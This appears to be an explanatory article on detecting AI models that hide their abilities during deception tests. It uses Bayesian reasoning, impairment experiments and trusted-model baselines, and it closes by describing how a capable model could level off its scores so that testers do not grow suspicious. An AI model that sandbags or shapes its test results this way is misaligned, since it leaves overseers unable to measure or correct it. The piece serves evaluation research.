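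A reply on the LessWrong copy of *Smoke without fire is scary* makes the same distinction with three equally likely possibilities: an honest model, a clumsy deceiver and a skilled one. The test catches only the clumsy deceiver. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a skilled deceiver rises from one-third to one-half, but the probability of any deception falls from two-thirds to one-half. Jermyn's argument therefore holds for skilled deceivers but not for deception in general.

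A forecaster who predicts that models are becoming more deceptive, then counts high deception scores as confirmation and low scores as concealment, can never be proved wrong. To avoid this, forecasters should publish their probabilities before the test and name a result that would make them less worried.

The answer also depends heavily on how often models that aren't concealing anything get low scores. If 5% of them do, instead of 30%, a low score raises the probability of concealment to 67%. If 80% do, it rises only slightly, to 11%. In debate experiments, a low score often has a cause other than concealment, such as a better honest opponent or training in honesty. A fall in false acceptance when the model argues alone would be more surprising without concealment, but a model that refused more often could still cause one.

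Another objection is that a model skilled enough to fool its testers would already be causing obvious trouble. Jermyn replied that a model could be able to recognize that it should hide some abilities without being capable of much more.

Jermyn suggested looking for concealment by impairing models in ways that might disrupt the concealment but leave some of the hidden abilities intact. The largest models might still hide these abilities, but models that could barely hide them before would fail to, so scores would peak at a larger model size than before. In a consultancy experiment, impairing a model should make it worse at defending false answers. If judges believed it more often afterwards, it had probably been hiding some of its ability. The impairment might instead have weakened its training to refuse, which counting refusals would show.

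Experimenters can also set a minimum expected score. Buhl and colleagues suggest using the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much a model could gain by exploring further. In a deception test, an older, trusted model that picks the best of many drafts could set this minimum. If a newer model were better at everything else but misled fewer judges than the older one, experimenters would have a specific reason to investigate.

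A capable model might foresee all these checks. Jermyn points out that if it expected a falling score to look suspicious, it could let its score level off instead. He thinks that once models pass some level of ability, developers should stop trusting behavioural tests, whatever the results. By Bayes' rule, if a model could always imitate an innocent one, it would be as likely as an innocent one to get any given score, so the probability of concealment would stay at 0.1 after every test.
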